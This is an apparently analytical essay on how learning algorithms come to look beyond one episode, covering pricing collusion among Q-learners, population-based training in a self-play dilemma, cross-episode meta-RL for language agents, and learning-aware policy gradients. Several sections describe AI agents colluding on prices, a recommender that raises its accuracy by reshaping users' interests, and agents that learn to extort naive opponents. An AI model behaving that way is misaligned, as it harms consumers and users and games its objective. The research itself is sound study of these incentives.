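Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, tested the implication of coupling that learners should need to keep meeting. They trained groups of four sellers. Some sellers kept the same partner throughout, while others were randomly re-paired about every 50 rounds. A tabular Q-learner with γ = 0.95 set each seller's price, and an attached small language model barely affected the price.

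The re-pairing resembles context swapping. The price history stays with the position in the market, so when a seller moves on, another seller faces the consequences of its last price. Keeping the same partner raised Δ in all twenty paired runs, by an average of 0.27 over training.

In half of the conditions, sellers couldn't see their rivals' prices and so couldn't punish a cut. When they also couldn't exchange messages, Δ was still 0.53 with a fixed partner and 0.26 with changing ones. Across the hidden-price conditions, a moderate price cut by a seller with a fixed partner would have raised its profit immediately and drawn no response at 80% of the starting points tested. Planning around a rival's response therefore can't explain prices like these. Arslan and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, so it deserves somewhat less weight than their main result.

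Arslan and colleagues ran further checks with a plain tabular Q-learner. Shuffling made no detectable difference when there were only two sellers, where it couldn't change who met whom. With synchronous learners, keeping the same partner no longer raised Δ, as the coupling account predicts, but prices also did not end up near the competitive level, which it doesn't predict. Partners' value tables were more alike than those of sellers who had never met, but the correlations were tiny (0.036 versus 0.017 with hidden prices). Arslan and colleagues treat coupling as a candidate explanation. Another possibility is that a seller with several partners responds to their average price, which is more competitive.

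Over a million rounds, the advantage of having a fixed partner grew to 0.77 when prices were hidden, but was only 0.22 when they were visible. Sellers with changing partners ended up near competitive profit when prices were hidden, but many eventually learned to price high when prices were visible. This fits the idea that sellers can plan when they see prices, and that otherwise high prices depend on the link between particular learners.

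### Q-learning against policy gradients

A simple policy gradient with a one-round return shouldn't become coupled in this way if neither player sees the past, for the same reason that REINFORCE defected in the self-play dilemma. If the rival currently cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 1 + 3q, so the average update favours defecting even if the two policies have drifted together over time. (Policy gradients that model how another agent learns are a different matter.)

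Arslan and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison. They tested Q-learning and an on-policy policy gradient, which learns only from its current policy's actions, with the same small table in the same market. They called an outcome collusive if Δ was above 0.6, the two sellers' profits were similar, and prices dropped and then recovered after a forced price cut. Q-learning sometimes met this standard, but the policy gradient met it in none of 265 final tests across 18 conditions and five random seeds.

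They also trained the language model by policy gradient without the Q-table. These are the profit levels for sellers that could see their rivals' prices:

| Learner | Partner | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning (Calvano and colleagues) | Fixed | 0.85 |
| Tabular Q-learning with a language model attached (Arslan and colleagues) | Fixed | 0.67 |
| Tabular Q-learning with a language model attached (Arslan and colleagues) | Changing | 0.47 |
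| Language model trained by policy gradient (Arslan and colleagues) | Fixed | 0.18 |
| Language model trained by policy gradient (Arslan and colleagues) | Changing | 0.11 |

The numbers come from different stages of training, so only large differences mean much. Random pricing would score about 0.38, so the policy-gradient sellers had learned to compete.

A policy-gradient agent could still keep prices high if it started with a collusive strategy. Arslan and colleagues installed a collusive equilibrium in the simple policy-gradient agent, and it survived in all 80 tests when the policy was nearly deterministic. With a more random policy, it survived in none of five seeds. The language model trained alone lost the equilibrium within 250 rounds. So the simple agent's difficulty was partly in finding the collusive strategy. Arslan and colleagues limit their claim to the training budgets and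 settings they tried.

The ranking is less clear among larger algorithms. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared tabular Q-learning with DQN, PPO and SAC in three markets. They used these settings:

| | Estimates or policy | Rounds | γ | Learning rate | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning | Table | 2,000,000 | 0.95 | 0.125 | 15 options |
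| DQN | Neural network | 200,000 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 15 options |
| PPO | Neural network | 200,000 | 0.99 | 0.00005 | Discrete or continuous |
| SAC | Neural network | 200,000 | 0.99 | 0.0003 | Continuous |

Tabular Q-learning colluded most overall, and PPO seemed least prone to collusion. In the simplest market, where customers always buy from the cheaper seller, only one version of PPO reached competitive prices. DQN and the others either colluded or settled on different prices for the two sellers. But when each seller could supply only part of the market, all the neural-network algorithms colluded, including PPO. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, these algorithms sometimes colluded and sometimes competed.

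Deng and colleagues describe stable prices anywhere between the competitive and monopoly levels as collusive, a range that runs from 0 to 0.5 in two of their markets. This standard is much looser than the one Arslan and colleagues applied.

A year later, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) reported a different result for DQN in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. DQN and PPO both generally settled closer to the competitive price, while tabular Q-learning again priced highest. High prices were even less likely when a DQN seller faced a PPO seller. If value-based learning kept prices high, DQN should have priced high too. These results instead separate tabular Q-learning from the two methods that use neural networks.

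Neural networks didn't reliably price competitively in other experiments either. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) reports that both PPO and DQN can learn to charge more than the competitive price. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that deep reinforcement learning reached a cooperative solution in some runs, and sooner than Q-learning. It still took about 50,000 rounds, which is nearly six years if prices change once an hour.

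### What else differs between the algorithms

In 2024, Deng and colleagues attributed their results to differences in exploration. PPO explores by sampling from the policy it is training, while Q-learning follows a separate schedule and can stop exploring before it has tested the alternatives properly. This explanation is consistent with the missed profits that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found, and with the simulations by Bertrand and colleagues in which more exploration ended cooperation.

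The number of available prices may matter just as much. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept the algorithm and the training time the same and divided the same price range more finely:

| Number of prices | Price measure (0 = competitive, 1 = monopoly) |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.23 |

A finer price grid has more states, so each one gets fewer visits. Refining the grid alone moved tabular Q-learning's prices most of the way to the competitive level, a bigger shift than many of the reported differences between algorithms. A comparison between a Q-learner with 15 prices and a SAC or PPO seller with a continuous range is therefore weak evidence about value-based learning itself.

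The discount factor is a less likely explanation for the results of Deng and colleagues. Their tabular learners gave later rounds less weight than their neural-network learners did, yet charged higher prices. The learning rates aren't comparable, because the tabular rate is the share of a table entry that each update replaces, while the neural-network rates scale steps in a network's parameters. The tabular learners also had ten times as many training rounds.

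Changing how much sellers remember can also reverse the result of a comparison. When prices are visible, a seller needs to remember only one round to learn a strategy like Pavlov, but remembering more rounds gives it more states to explore. Deng and colleagues found in 2025 that the prices set by tabular Q-learning depended heavily on what information the sellers had.

PPO and SAC also have bootstrapping critics, so the comparisons by Deng and colleagues don't test a policy gradient without value estimates.

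## Selection among a population of learners

A policy-gradient agent with a one-step return defects in the self-play dilemma because its update never credits cooperation with the reward that follows. Krueger and colleagues got the same kind of agent to cooperate by training many agents in parallel and regularly overwriting the lowest scorers with copies of the highest scorers. They did not change the agents' reward, discount factor or update.

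This is a form of meta-learning in which the copying is the outer loop and each agent's ordinary training is an inner loop. The inner loop is as short-sighted as before.

### Population-based training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the procedure as a way to tune hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that a programmer would otherwise choose in advance. In the version that Krueger and colleagues use, each learner first trains on its own for T steps, called the interval. The outer loop then does three things:

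1. It scores each learner by its reward on the last step of the interval.
2. It replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%, including both their parameters and their settings.
3. It changes the settings slightly at random. Jaderberg and colleagues multiply each one by 0.8 or 1.2.

In the self-play dilemma, the only setting is the learning rate, but the second step of population-based training also copies the parameter that determines how often an agent cooperates. Krueger and colleagues point out that most tuning methods can influence parameters only through the settings, and that population-based training also intervenes many times during a single run.

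The experiments used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. Cooperation was more common in larger populations and with shorter intervals, and large populations often failed the test. Similarly, in the supervised-learning version of the test, when the outer loop was added, learners often made the prediction that raised their present error and lowered their later error.

Krueger and colleagues expected larger populations to matter because they are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, which selection can then copy. With the same random starting parameters as before, the most cooperative agent typically starts by cooperating about 82% of the time in a population of 10, about 92% in a population of 100, and about 96% in a population of 1,000.

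More surprisingly, agents did not need a long interval to cooperate, which would have let the outer loop compare them over many steps. They cooperated even at T = 1, when the outer loop used only one step's reward, as REINFORCE does.

### Five agents and one defector

Krueger and colleagues explain this with a small example. Five agents always cooperate, and there is no inner loop. Agent 1 then switches to defecting. It gets ½ while the others get 0, so the outer loop copies it over another agent, say agent 2. On the next step, agent 2 defects for the first time and gets ½, but agent 1 has now defected twice in a row and gets −½. The outer loop copies agent 2 over agent 1, which changes nothing because both are defectors.

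They stop there and say that the cycle repeats. However, the third step is different, because both defectors have now used up the benefit of earlier cooperation:

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3–5 | Copying afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, ½ | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | 1 replaces 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −½ | Defects, ½ | Cooperate, 0 | 2 replaces 1 (no change) |
| 3 | Defects, −½ | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 1 |
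| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 1 (no change) |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 2 |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 2 (no change) |
| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | None needed |

A defector scores well for one step, which is long enough to make one copy of itself. It then scores below the cooperators, and they replace it. An agent converted to cooperation gets −1 on its first step because it inherits a defection, but it remains a cooperator because the agent that overwrites it is also a cooperator.

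At T = 1, selection can protect cooperation in this example when it is already common, but can't establish it. If all five agents defect and one switches to cooperating, it gets −1 and a defector immediately replaces it. At T = 2, selection can also establish cooperation. A lone cooperator has had time to benefit from its own cooperation by the last step of the interval, so it scores 0 while the defectors score −½. A lone defector among cooperators scores −½ and never spreads.

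### Longer horizons and inherited rewards

Krueger and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. The outer loop may optimize over a longer period than the inner loop, or it may exploit the correlation between policy and state, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too.

Their control with a second layer of REINFORCE, which led to cooperation only when T was above 1, separates the two. That outer loop has a longer horizon than the inner one but doesn't compare whole agents. A longer horizon is therefore enough to cause cooperation, but it can't be the reason why population-based training caused cooperation at T = 1. (Q-learning with γ = 0 was the opposite control, with the correlation but no outer loop.)

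By the earlier block calculation, the REINFORCE outer loop adds to the pressure to defect at T = 1. At T = 10, its slope is +4, but the inner loop makes ten updates for each outer update, each with a slope of −½. The outer loop's step size must therefore be at least 1.25 times the inner loop's to outweigh these updates. At T = 100, the two step sizes need only be about equal.

Population-based training gives a different result at T = 1 because it compares agents that start the step in different states. The inherited point cancels in a REINFORCE update, but when the outer loop compares a habitual cooperator with a habitual defector, the cooperator's score usually includes that point and the defector's usually doesn't.

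*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) treats natural selection and machine learning in one framework, where the force exerted by an outer loop is the regression of fitness on individuals' starting parameters. Across a population of agents that each cooperate with a constant probability p, average reward rises with p at a rate of ½, even though each agent's own policy gradient is −½.

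At T = 1, the resulting behaviour is non-myopic but doesn't involve cross-episode planning, because no estimate or gradient in the system represents how cooperating affects the next step. The REINFORCE outer loop with T above 1 does have such a gradient.

### Rotating the learners

Context swapping moves each learner to another copy of the environment after every step, which removes the link between its policy and the state it inherits. There are as many copies as learners, so if there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to the same copy before the next round. The point that a cooperator leaves behind then makes another learner more likely to outrank the cooperator.

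The expected reward is now p′ − p/2 − ½, where p′ is the probability that the copy's previous occupant cooperated. If p′ is unrelated to p, the expected reward falls at a rate of ½ as p rises. The outer loop then pushes p down, as the inner loop does.

In the five-agent example, swapping reverses the outcome. Suppose everything begins as before, but each agent moves on after every step:

| Defectors after the copying on step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
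|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without swapping | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| With swapping | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

On the second step, agent 5 moves into the copy where agent 1 defected. It cooperates, gets −1 and is replaced by a defector. Agents 1 and 2 move into copies that cooperators have just left, and each gets ½. This repeats until no cooperators are left to exploit.

In the experiments, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain REINFORCE. It worked with both Q-learning and the REINFORCE outer loop. The main exception was population-based training with 10 learners and T = 1, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

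One possible reason is that a small population soon consists of close relatives. If the previous occupant of an environment is a copy of the learner that moves in, p′ is no longer unrelated to p, and selection has few differences to act on. Early luck could then determine how cooperative the whole population is, until the gradient gradually corrects it. Recording how many of the original agents still have descendants could test this guess.

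### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also tested population-based training in a toy model of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. On each step a user arrives, and a small neural network predicts which article they will click and chooses one to put at the top. The network learns from the user's actual click by supervised learning, so this experiment doesn't involve a policy gradient.

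The recommendation has two lasting effects. Users of that type become more or less likely to visit the site, depending on how much they like the top article, and they become more interested in its topic. A network can therefore become more accurate either by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict.

The experiment had 20 learners and T = 10. The outer loop ranked the learners by accuracy and copied networks without tuning any settings. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with this outer loop and 20 without it, using matching random seeds.

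Population-based training made the networks accurate sooner. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and their interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. These results held for other settings of the model as long as the user types began about equally common and the audience changed faster than individual interests.

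A more accurate network shows people articles they like, which attracts more of the same users and strengthens their interests. Faster shifts could therefore result from higher accuracy, even if the outer loop didn't select networks for changing their audience. To account for this, Krueger and colleagues compared the amount of change at equal levels of accuracy. Population-based training produced more change only when accuracy was above 60%, and produced less at low accuracy. They take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can pick up on the incentive.

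I find this less convincing than the self-play result. Changing the audience raises accuracy, so comparing networks at equal accuracy doesn't hold everything else constant. A network might reach 70% accuracy by predicting well or by having an easy audience, and the outer loop could change how common each is. A better test would move each trained network to a new audience and measure how much of its accuracy remained.

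Context swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far the users changed under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable for this environment because the 20 audiences develop different interests, so a network that has adapted to one audience then has to serve another that wants different things. In the self-play dilemma, the copies differ only in the previous action, and the best response is the same in every copy.

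### Selection against the gradient

Selection can easily outweigh gradient updates in the self-play dilemma. If the worst fifth of the population are defectors and the best fifth are cooperators, one round of copying raises the share of cooperators by 20 percentage points. If an agent has a 50% chance of cooperating, an average REINFORCE update with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers that chance by only about 0.3 points. A hundred such updates would lower it to about 25%, so at T = 100 the gradient lowers cooperation between rounds by about as much as the strongest possible selection can raise it in one round. This probably explains why shorter intervals led to more cooperation.

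Selection is usually weaker than that because one step's reward is a noisy score. An agent with a constant p gets the highest reward, ½, by cooperating and then defecting, which has probability p(1 − p). It gets the lowest reward, −1, with the same probability. While most policies are still quite random, these two outcomes fill most of the top and bottom fifths, so copying depends largely on luck. Cooperators gain a clear advantage only when enough agents behave consistently for scores of 0 and −½ to affect who gets copied.

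The outer loop could also protect cooperation by selecting for low learning rates. Slow learners that happen to start out cooperative stay cooperative for longer, so they should survive more rounds of selection. The outer loop copies their learning rates along with their policies.

Population-based training also tends to lower learning rates in ordinary tasks, for a different reason. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) explains that a lower rate often improves performance immediately but makes it harder to find better solutions later. Selecting too often removes agents that are still exploring. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes the same weakness and notes that good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training.

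Doulazmi and colleagues trained 32 PPO agents on simulated robots and selected among them every million steps. On Walker2D, a two-legged robot, population-based training scored 3,822 after 50 million steps, compared with 3,309 for random search, which tries different settings without copying. After a billion steps, population-based training had reached only 3,870, while random search had reached 7,005. By then it was behind random search on four of the five robots.

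Frequent selection made training more short-sighted on the robots but produced more far-sighted behaviour in the dilemma, probably because the benefit takes longer to arrive on the robots. Cooperation raises reward on the next step, so even selection at every step can favour a lineage that keeps cooperating. Exploration may take many millions of steps to raise reward, and by then frequent selection has already removed the agents that explore. If cooperating in the dilemma lowered reward by ½ immediately and raised it by 1 only after 100 steps, selecting at every step would probably favour defectors.

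### Choosing among checkpoints and training runs

Machine-learning developers often save checkpoints, copies of a model at different points in training, and keep the one that scores best. They may also train several models with different settings and discard most of them. Population-based training remains popular in reinforcement learning, according to Doulazmi and colleagues. All three practices are forms of selection, but they usually differ from the self-play experiment in how often selection happens and in what carries over between episodes.

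In reinforcement-learning experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues used populations of 10 to 80 agents and waited between 1 million and 10 million steps before an agent could be replaced. They scored agents on their last ten episodes. Even at this pace, selection raised average performance on a set of 3D game levels from 93% to 106% of the human level. Copying weights without tuning any settings gave part of the improvement. Doulazmi and colleagues also found that copying alone could help, because it spreads the results of lucky exploration.

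But an agent has far more gradient updates between rounds than in the self-play test at T = 1. If those updates penalize a behaviour, little of it may be left for the outer loop to select. In the dilemma, 3,000 average updates at a learning rate of 0.1 would reduce even an 82% cooperation rate to below 1%, so picking the best of ten such agents at the end would mean picking among defectors. However, a slow learner that still cooperated or a behaviour that the gradient didn't penalize would have an advantage.

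The more important difference is that developers commonly score checkpoints on a fixed set of tasks, each starting from the same conditions. A model that sacrificed reward in one task couldn't improve the next, so it would get a lower score. Selecting checkpoints this way should therefore favour myopic behaviour, however many checkpoints there are. This is an inference from the dilemma, and none of these experiments tested it.

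Suppose, however, that a company runs a month-long live trial of two recommenders, each with its own group of users. If one made its users easier to please in the first week, it would score better for the rest of the month, and the company might keep it for that reason. Assigning each visit to one of the two at random would work much like context swapping, removing much of that advantage because both recommenders would share the changed users.

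Some newer outer loops do not change the model's weights. In *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026), an inner loop repeatedly revises an agent's harness for a single task. The harness is the software around the model that provides what it works with, including its instructions and tools. The outer loop then changes the revision procedure based on how quickly and how well the inner loop improved the agent's performance across many tasks.

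Here the outer loop's score covers several rounds by design. A revision that made the agent worse in one round but easier to improve in the next could raise that score, and the outer loop would then favor the procedure that produced the revision. Unlike cooperation at T = 1, this wouldn't depend on a correlation between the present policy and an inherited state, because the score includes the later improvement.

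## Policy gradients given a return that spans several episodes

Selection can favour far-sighted agents even when their own updates are short-sighted. A more direct way to produce far-sighted agents is to extend the return to include reward from later episodes. In the self-play dilemma, REINFORCE favoured cooperation once the return covered three steps. Researchers have also extended the return in much larger systems, usually to encourage exploration. If policy gradients tended towards myopia regardless of the return, these agents should still neglect later episodes.

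Agents in these systems carry over mostly information from one episode to the next. Suppose an agent plays two one-step episodes in the same environment. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.6. A risky action always gives 1 in half of all environments and always gives 0 in the rest, and the agent isn't told which kind it is in. Trying the risky action first gives 0.5 on average, 0.1 less than the safe action. But the agent can then repeat the risky action if it gave 1 and choose the safe action otherwise, which makes its average reward in the second episode 0.8 instead of 0.6.

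With a one-episode return, the average update favours the safe action by 0.1. If the return adds the second episode's reward with weight w, the average update favours the risky action when 0.2w exceeds 0.1, that is, when w > ½. The agent must also remember the first result and have some tendency to act on it. Otherwise the second episode's reward is the same whatever the agent tried first, and even a two-episode return favours the safe action.

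### Memory that lasts for a whole trial

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained agents to maximize the total discounted reward of a trial, which consisted of several episodes in the same randomly drawn environment. Each episode began from a fresh starting state, but the agent was a recurrent neural network whose internal memory lasted until the end of the trial. The network also received its last action, its last reward and a flag marking the end of an episode.

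The network's weights change slowly over many trials, while its memory changes within each one. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximizing reward over the whole trial requires the agent to explore early, so that it can earn more in the remaining episodes.

The clearest evidence comes from a task in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms with unknown chances of winning. Each pull counts as an episode. These are the average total winnings with 50 arms:

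| Pulls in a trial | Greedy rule | RL² | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 78.0 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| 500 | 402.8 | 438.9 | 463.7 |

The greedy rule picks the arm with the best estimated chance of winning, after starting each arm with one imaginary win and one imaginary loss. Duan and colleagues drew the true chances uniformly between 0 and 1, so this estimate equals the expected reward of the next pull. The greedy rule is therefore the best an agent can do if it cares only about the present episode. To beat it by about 7 wins in 100 pulls, the trained agent must sometimes have chosen arms that looked worse at the time. (The Gittins index is a rule that human researchers designed to balance exploration against immediate reward.)

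Duan and colleagues also trained agents to find a target in small mazes, with two episodes per maze. Successful searches took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so the agents used information from the first episode in the second. This is weaker evidence that they gave up reward in the first episode, because an agent maximizing only that episode's reward would also have had to search for the target.

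These agents used TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, with a learned baseline. On the slot machines, λ was only 0.3, so the credit for each action depended heavily on the baseline's estimates of later reward. The result shows that a policy-gradient method can learn to give up reward in one episode to get more in later ones, but it doesn't show that bootstrapping is unnecessary in a task of this size.

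### Language agents that get several attempts

A language model can use its context window, the text it can read at one time, instead of recurrent memory. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the environment resets after every episode but the whole transcript stays in the context. The model can then adapt between episodes without changing its weights.

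Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to make up to three attempts at each task. Every attempt started from the same state. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong, and this stayed in its context along with the transcript. The trial ended at the first success. Their method, LaMer, credits each action with

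return = reward from the rest of this attempt + γ_traj × reward from the next attempt + γ_traj² × reward from the one after

The discount between attempts, γ_traj, was 0.6 by default. A success earned 10 points, so ignoring the discount within an attempt, its discounted value at the start of the trial was 10 if it came on the first attempt, 6 on the second and 3.6 on the third.

LaMer's default optimizer was GiGPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that compares attempts at the same task with one another and has no critic to estimate values. An earlier action could therefore receive credit for reward in a later attempt only through observed returns.

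Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with the same model trained by GiGPO on separate attempts. The three tasks were Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes; MineSweeper, on a small board with three hidden mines; and Webshop, a simulated online shop. These are the percentages of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts:

| Task | Training | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Separate attempts | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
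| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | Separate attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | Separate attempts | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

On the first attempt in MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than the model trained on separate attempts, but by the second it did much better. As in the two-action example, it seems to give up some reward in the first episode to get more later. With γ_traj at 0.6, LaMer's success rates in MineSweeper give a return of about 6.0 points per trial, compared with 5.4 for the other model. With these success rates, LaMer has the higher return whenever γ_traj is above about 0.36 in MineSweeper or 0.33 in Webshop.

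However, LaMer's first attempts may have been weaker because it was trained on fewer of them. Both methods generated 24 attempts per task for each update, but only eight of LaMer's were first attempts. Exploring for the sake of later attempts also doesn't always make the first one worse. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the MineSweeper comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, another language model, LaMer did better on the first attempt too, at 47.7% against 39.1%.

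Because a LaMer trial ends at the first success, failing on purpose only delays and reduces the reward. LaMer can favour a strategy that lowers the chance of immediate success in order to learn more, but it gives the agent no incentive to give up a certain success.

Part of the improvement comes from memory alone. The model trained on separate attempts succeeded within three MineSweeper attempts 55.1% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues let it read its earlier transcripts and reflections, that rose to 60.4%, still well below LaMer's 74.4%. Writing a reflection is an unusually direct case of learning for a later episode, because it can't improve the attempt that has just failed. LaMer trained the model to write reflections using the reward from the next attempt. In MineSweeper, the success rate was higher with only the reflections in memory (80.5%) than with only the transcripts (69.5%).

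Jiang and colleagues then varied γ_traj. Success within three attempts was highest at about 0.6 in Sokoban and Webshop and at about 0.9 in MineSweeper, so putting more weight on later attempts did not always help. The higher value for MineSweeper makes sense because a failed attempt reveals where some of the mines are, whereas the whole Sokoban board is visible from the start. Measuring whether success on the first attempt falls as γ_traj rises would test more directly whether the agent sacrifices that attempt to do better on later ones.

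*MAGE* (2026) isolates the effect of the return better, because it compares three versions that all use a series of attempts and differ only in how the agent gets credit. The first credits an action only with reward from its own attempt, and the second adds reward from later attempts, as LaMer does. The third, MAGE's own, replaces each attempt's reward with its improvement over the previous attempt. It did best, with success rates of 91.4% in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and 100% in Webshop. The first version also led to some improvement, but its final averages were lower.

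Rewarding improvement moves credit towards the end of the trial. Suppose the agent makes three attempts and γ_traj is 0.6. For an action in the first attempt, LaMer's return weights the rewards from the three attempts by 1, 0.6 and 0.36. A return that sums discounted improvements instead weights them by 0.4, 0.24 and 0.36, because each reward is also subtracted when calculating the next attempt's improvement. With no discount, these weights would be 0, 0 and 1, and the agent would have no incentive to succeed before the last attempt.

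The LaMer-style return was less reliable in this comparison. The agent trained with it reached 89.8% in ALFWorld but failed in Webshop, where Jiang and colleagues' own agent had done well. The effect of a longer return evidently depends on other training details.

### How far ahead a policy learns to look

*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) makes a finer comparison by varying the discount within a single episode. The experiment shows how closely a policy gradient's lookahead follows its return, but it doesn't test learning across episodes.

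The agent had to identify one of four hidden targets. Before answering, it could use any of six tools that gave noisy clues, with a penalty for each use. Some tools were useful mainly in sequence, because one narrowed the targets to a pair and another could then distinguish between those two. A scoring rule rewarded each call for how much it raised the probability of the best answer, minus the penalty. The discount γ set how much the scores of later calls counted towards the current one.

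Wu and colleagues trained small transformers with PPO at ten values of γ. They set λ to 1, so each update used the complete observed return and the critic served only as a baseline. They then compared the trained policies with several fixed rules. The one-step rule values a call only for the answer it would allow immediately, the two-step rule considers one further call, and the full planner considers every remaining call. The agreement figures come from 1,024 situations in which the one-step rule and the full planner prefer different actions:

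| γ | Closest rule overall | Agrees with one-step rule | Agrees with full planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One-step | 90.5% | 6.9% |
| 0.50 | One-step | 72.1% | 21.0% |
| 0.70 | Two-step | 42.4% | 49.0% |
| 0.85 | Two-step | 17.5% | 76.7% |
| 0.90 | Mixed | 11.4% | 84.3% |
| 0.95 | Full planner | 8.8% | 87.8% |
| 1 | Full planner | 8.8% | 87.9% |

The policies became more far-sighted as the discount factor rose, even without bootstrapping to carry later reward back. Wu and colleagues point out that a discount factor doesn't correspond to an exact number of steps. At γ = 0.7, a score two calls later still has a weight of 0.49, so "two-step" only describes which of their rules the behaviour most resembled.

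In a related experiment, Wu and colleagues compared agents rewarded only for the final answer with short-sighted agents trained on one-step scores. They could read the probabilities of the four targets from both networks' internal activations with similar accuracy, so the short-sighted agents did not simply know less. But when the number of remaining calls was raised from two to four, the short-sighted agents' action probabilities shifted by only 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.187 for the agents rewarded for the final answer.

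This agrees with Wei Dai's expectation that gradient descent would adjust how far ahead a network looks. But these networks started from random weights, so they had no far-sighted goal for training to remove.

### Influencing how an opponent learns

An agent's actions can also affect later episodes by changing the opponent's policy. The simple policy gradient in the pricing experiments treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, so its updates ignore the risk of provoking the rival into cutting prices later. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, derived an update that accounts for how the opponent learns.

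In the main test, two agents play a series of games, each consisting of many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both agents get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets -1. One agent, a naive learner, updates its policy after each batch of parallel games, using only that batch. The other, the learning-aware agent, remembers earlier games, and its return covers the whole series.

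Extending the return is not enough here, because the opponent learns from a batch of parallel games. Suppose the batch has 100 games and the agent loses 1 point by cooperating in one of them. Cooperating also slightly changes the opponent's update, which later earns the agent an extra 0.02 points in each game. The agent therefore loses 1 point and gains 2 in total. An ordinary policy gradient credits the action only with its effects in its own game, a loss of 1 and a gain of 0.02, so the update favours defection.

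Meulemans and colleagues' update credits each action with the current return from its own game and later returns from all the parallel games. When they trained agents with an ordinary policy gradient that ignored the other games, the whole group ended up defecting, even though the return spanned the same series of games. A policy gradient can thus remain short-sighted in practice if it doesn't credit actions with their effects outside their own trajectory.

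Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, that is, to push them into cooperating on unequal terms. Within a series, the naive learner defected less in the early games, and the learning-aware agent exploited its cooperation towards the end. This is expected because the return contains less and less future reward as the series goes on.

Learning-aware agents cooperated on more equal terms when Meulemans and colleagues trained them in a mixed group, against both naive learners and one another. By playing naive learners, the agents learned that their actions could change an opponent's later behaviour. Extortion didn't work well between two learning-aware agents, so playing each other pushed them towards cooperation.

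A group of only learning-aware agents failed to escape mutual defection. These agents update only after a whole series of episodes, so no opponent's parameters changed during the period the return covered. The return was long enough, but it included no examples of an opponent learning from an agent's actions.

The results also held in a simple video game in which two players collect apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. Learning-aware agents from mixed groups shared the cleaning more evenly and attacked each other less than agents that learned by the earlier methods. Meulemans and colleagues used a standard method that reduces noise in the updates with value estimates, so these experiments, unlike LaMer's, don't show what a policy gradient can do without a critic.

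### The extra term in a performative policy gradient

An opponent that learns is one example of the policy-dependent environments in performative reinforcement learning. Write the expected return as V(π, E), where E is the environment that results from the policy π. Changing the policy's parameters then has two effects:

full gradient = effect of changing π with E fixed + effect of the resulting change in E with π fixed

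An ordinary policy gradient uses only the first term, and a performative policy gradient adds the second. In the self-play dilemma, the first term is −½ and the second is +1.

Without the second term, training can settle on a performatively stable policy, such as always defecting in the self-play dilemma. Bell and colleagues' ratifiable policies meet essentially the same condition, so value-based and policy-gradient methods can get stuck on the same policy when they treat the environment as fixed.

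The second term is harder to estimate. REINFORCE compares the rewards of different actions under one policy, so it can't estimate what would have happened if the environment had responded to another policy. A learner can instead deploy slightly different policies and compare their results. It can also model the response, as in LOLA, an earlier learning-aware method that differentiates through the opponent's expected updates.

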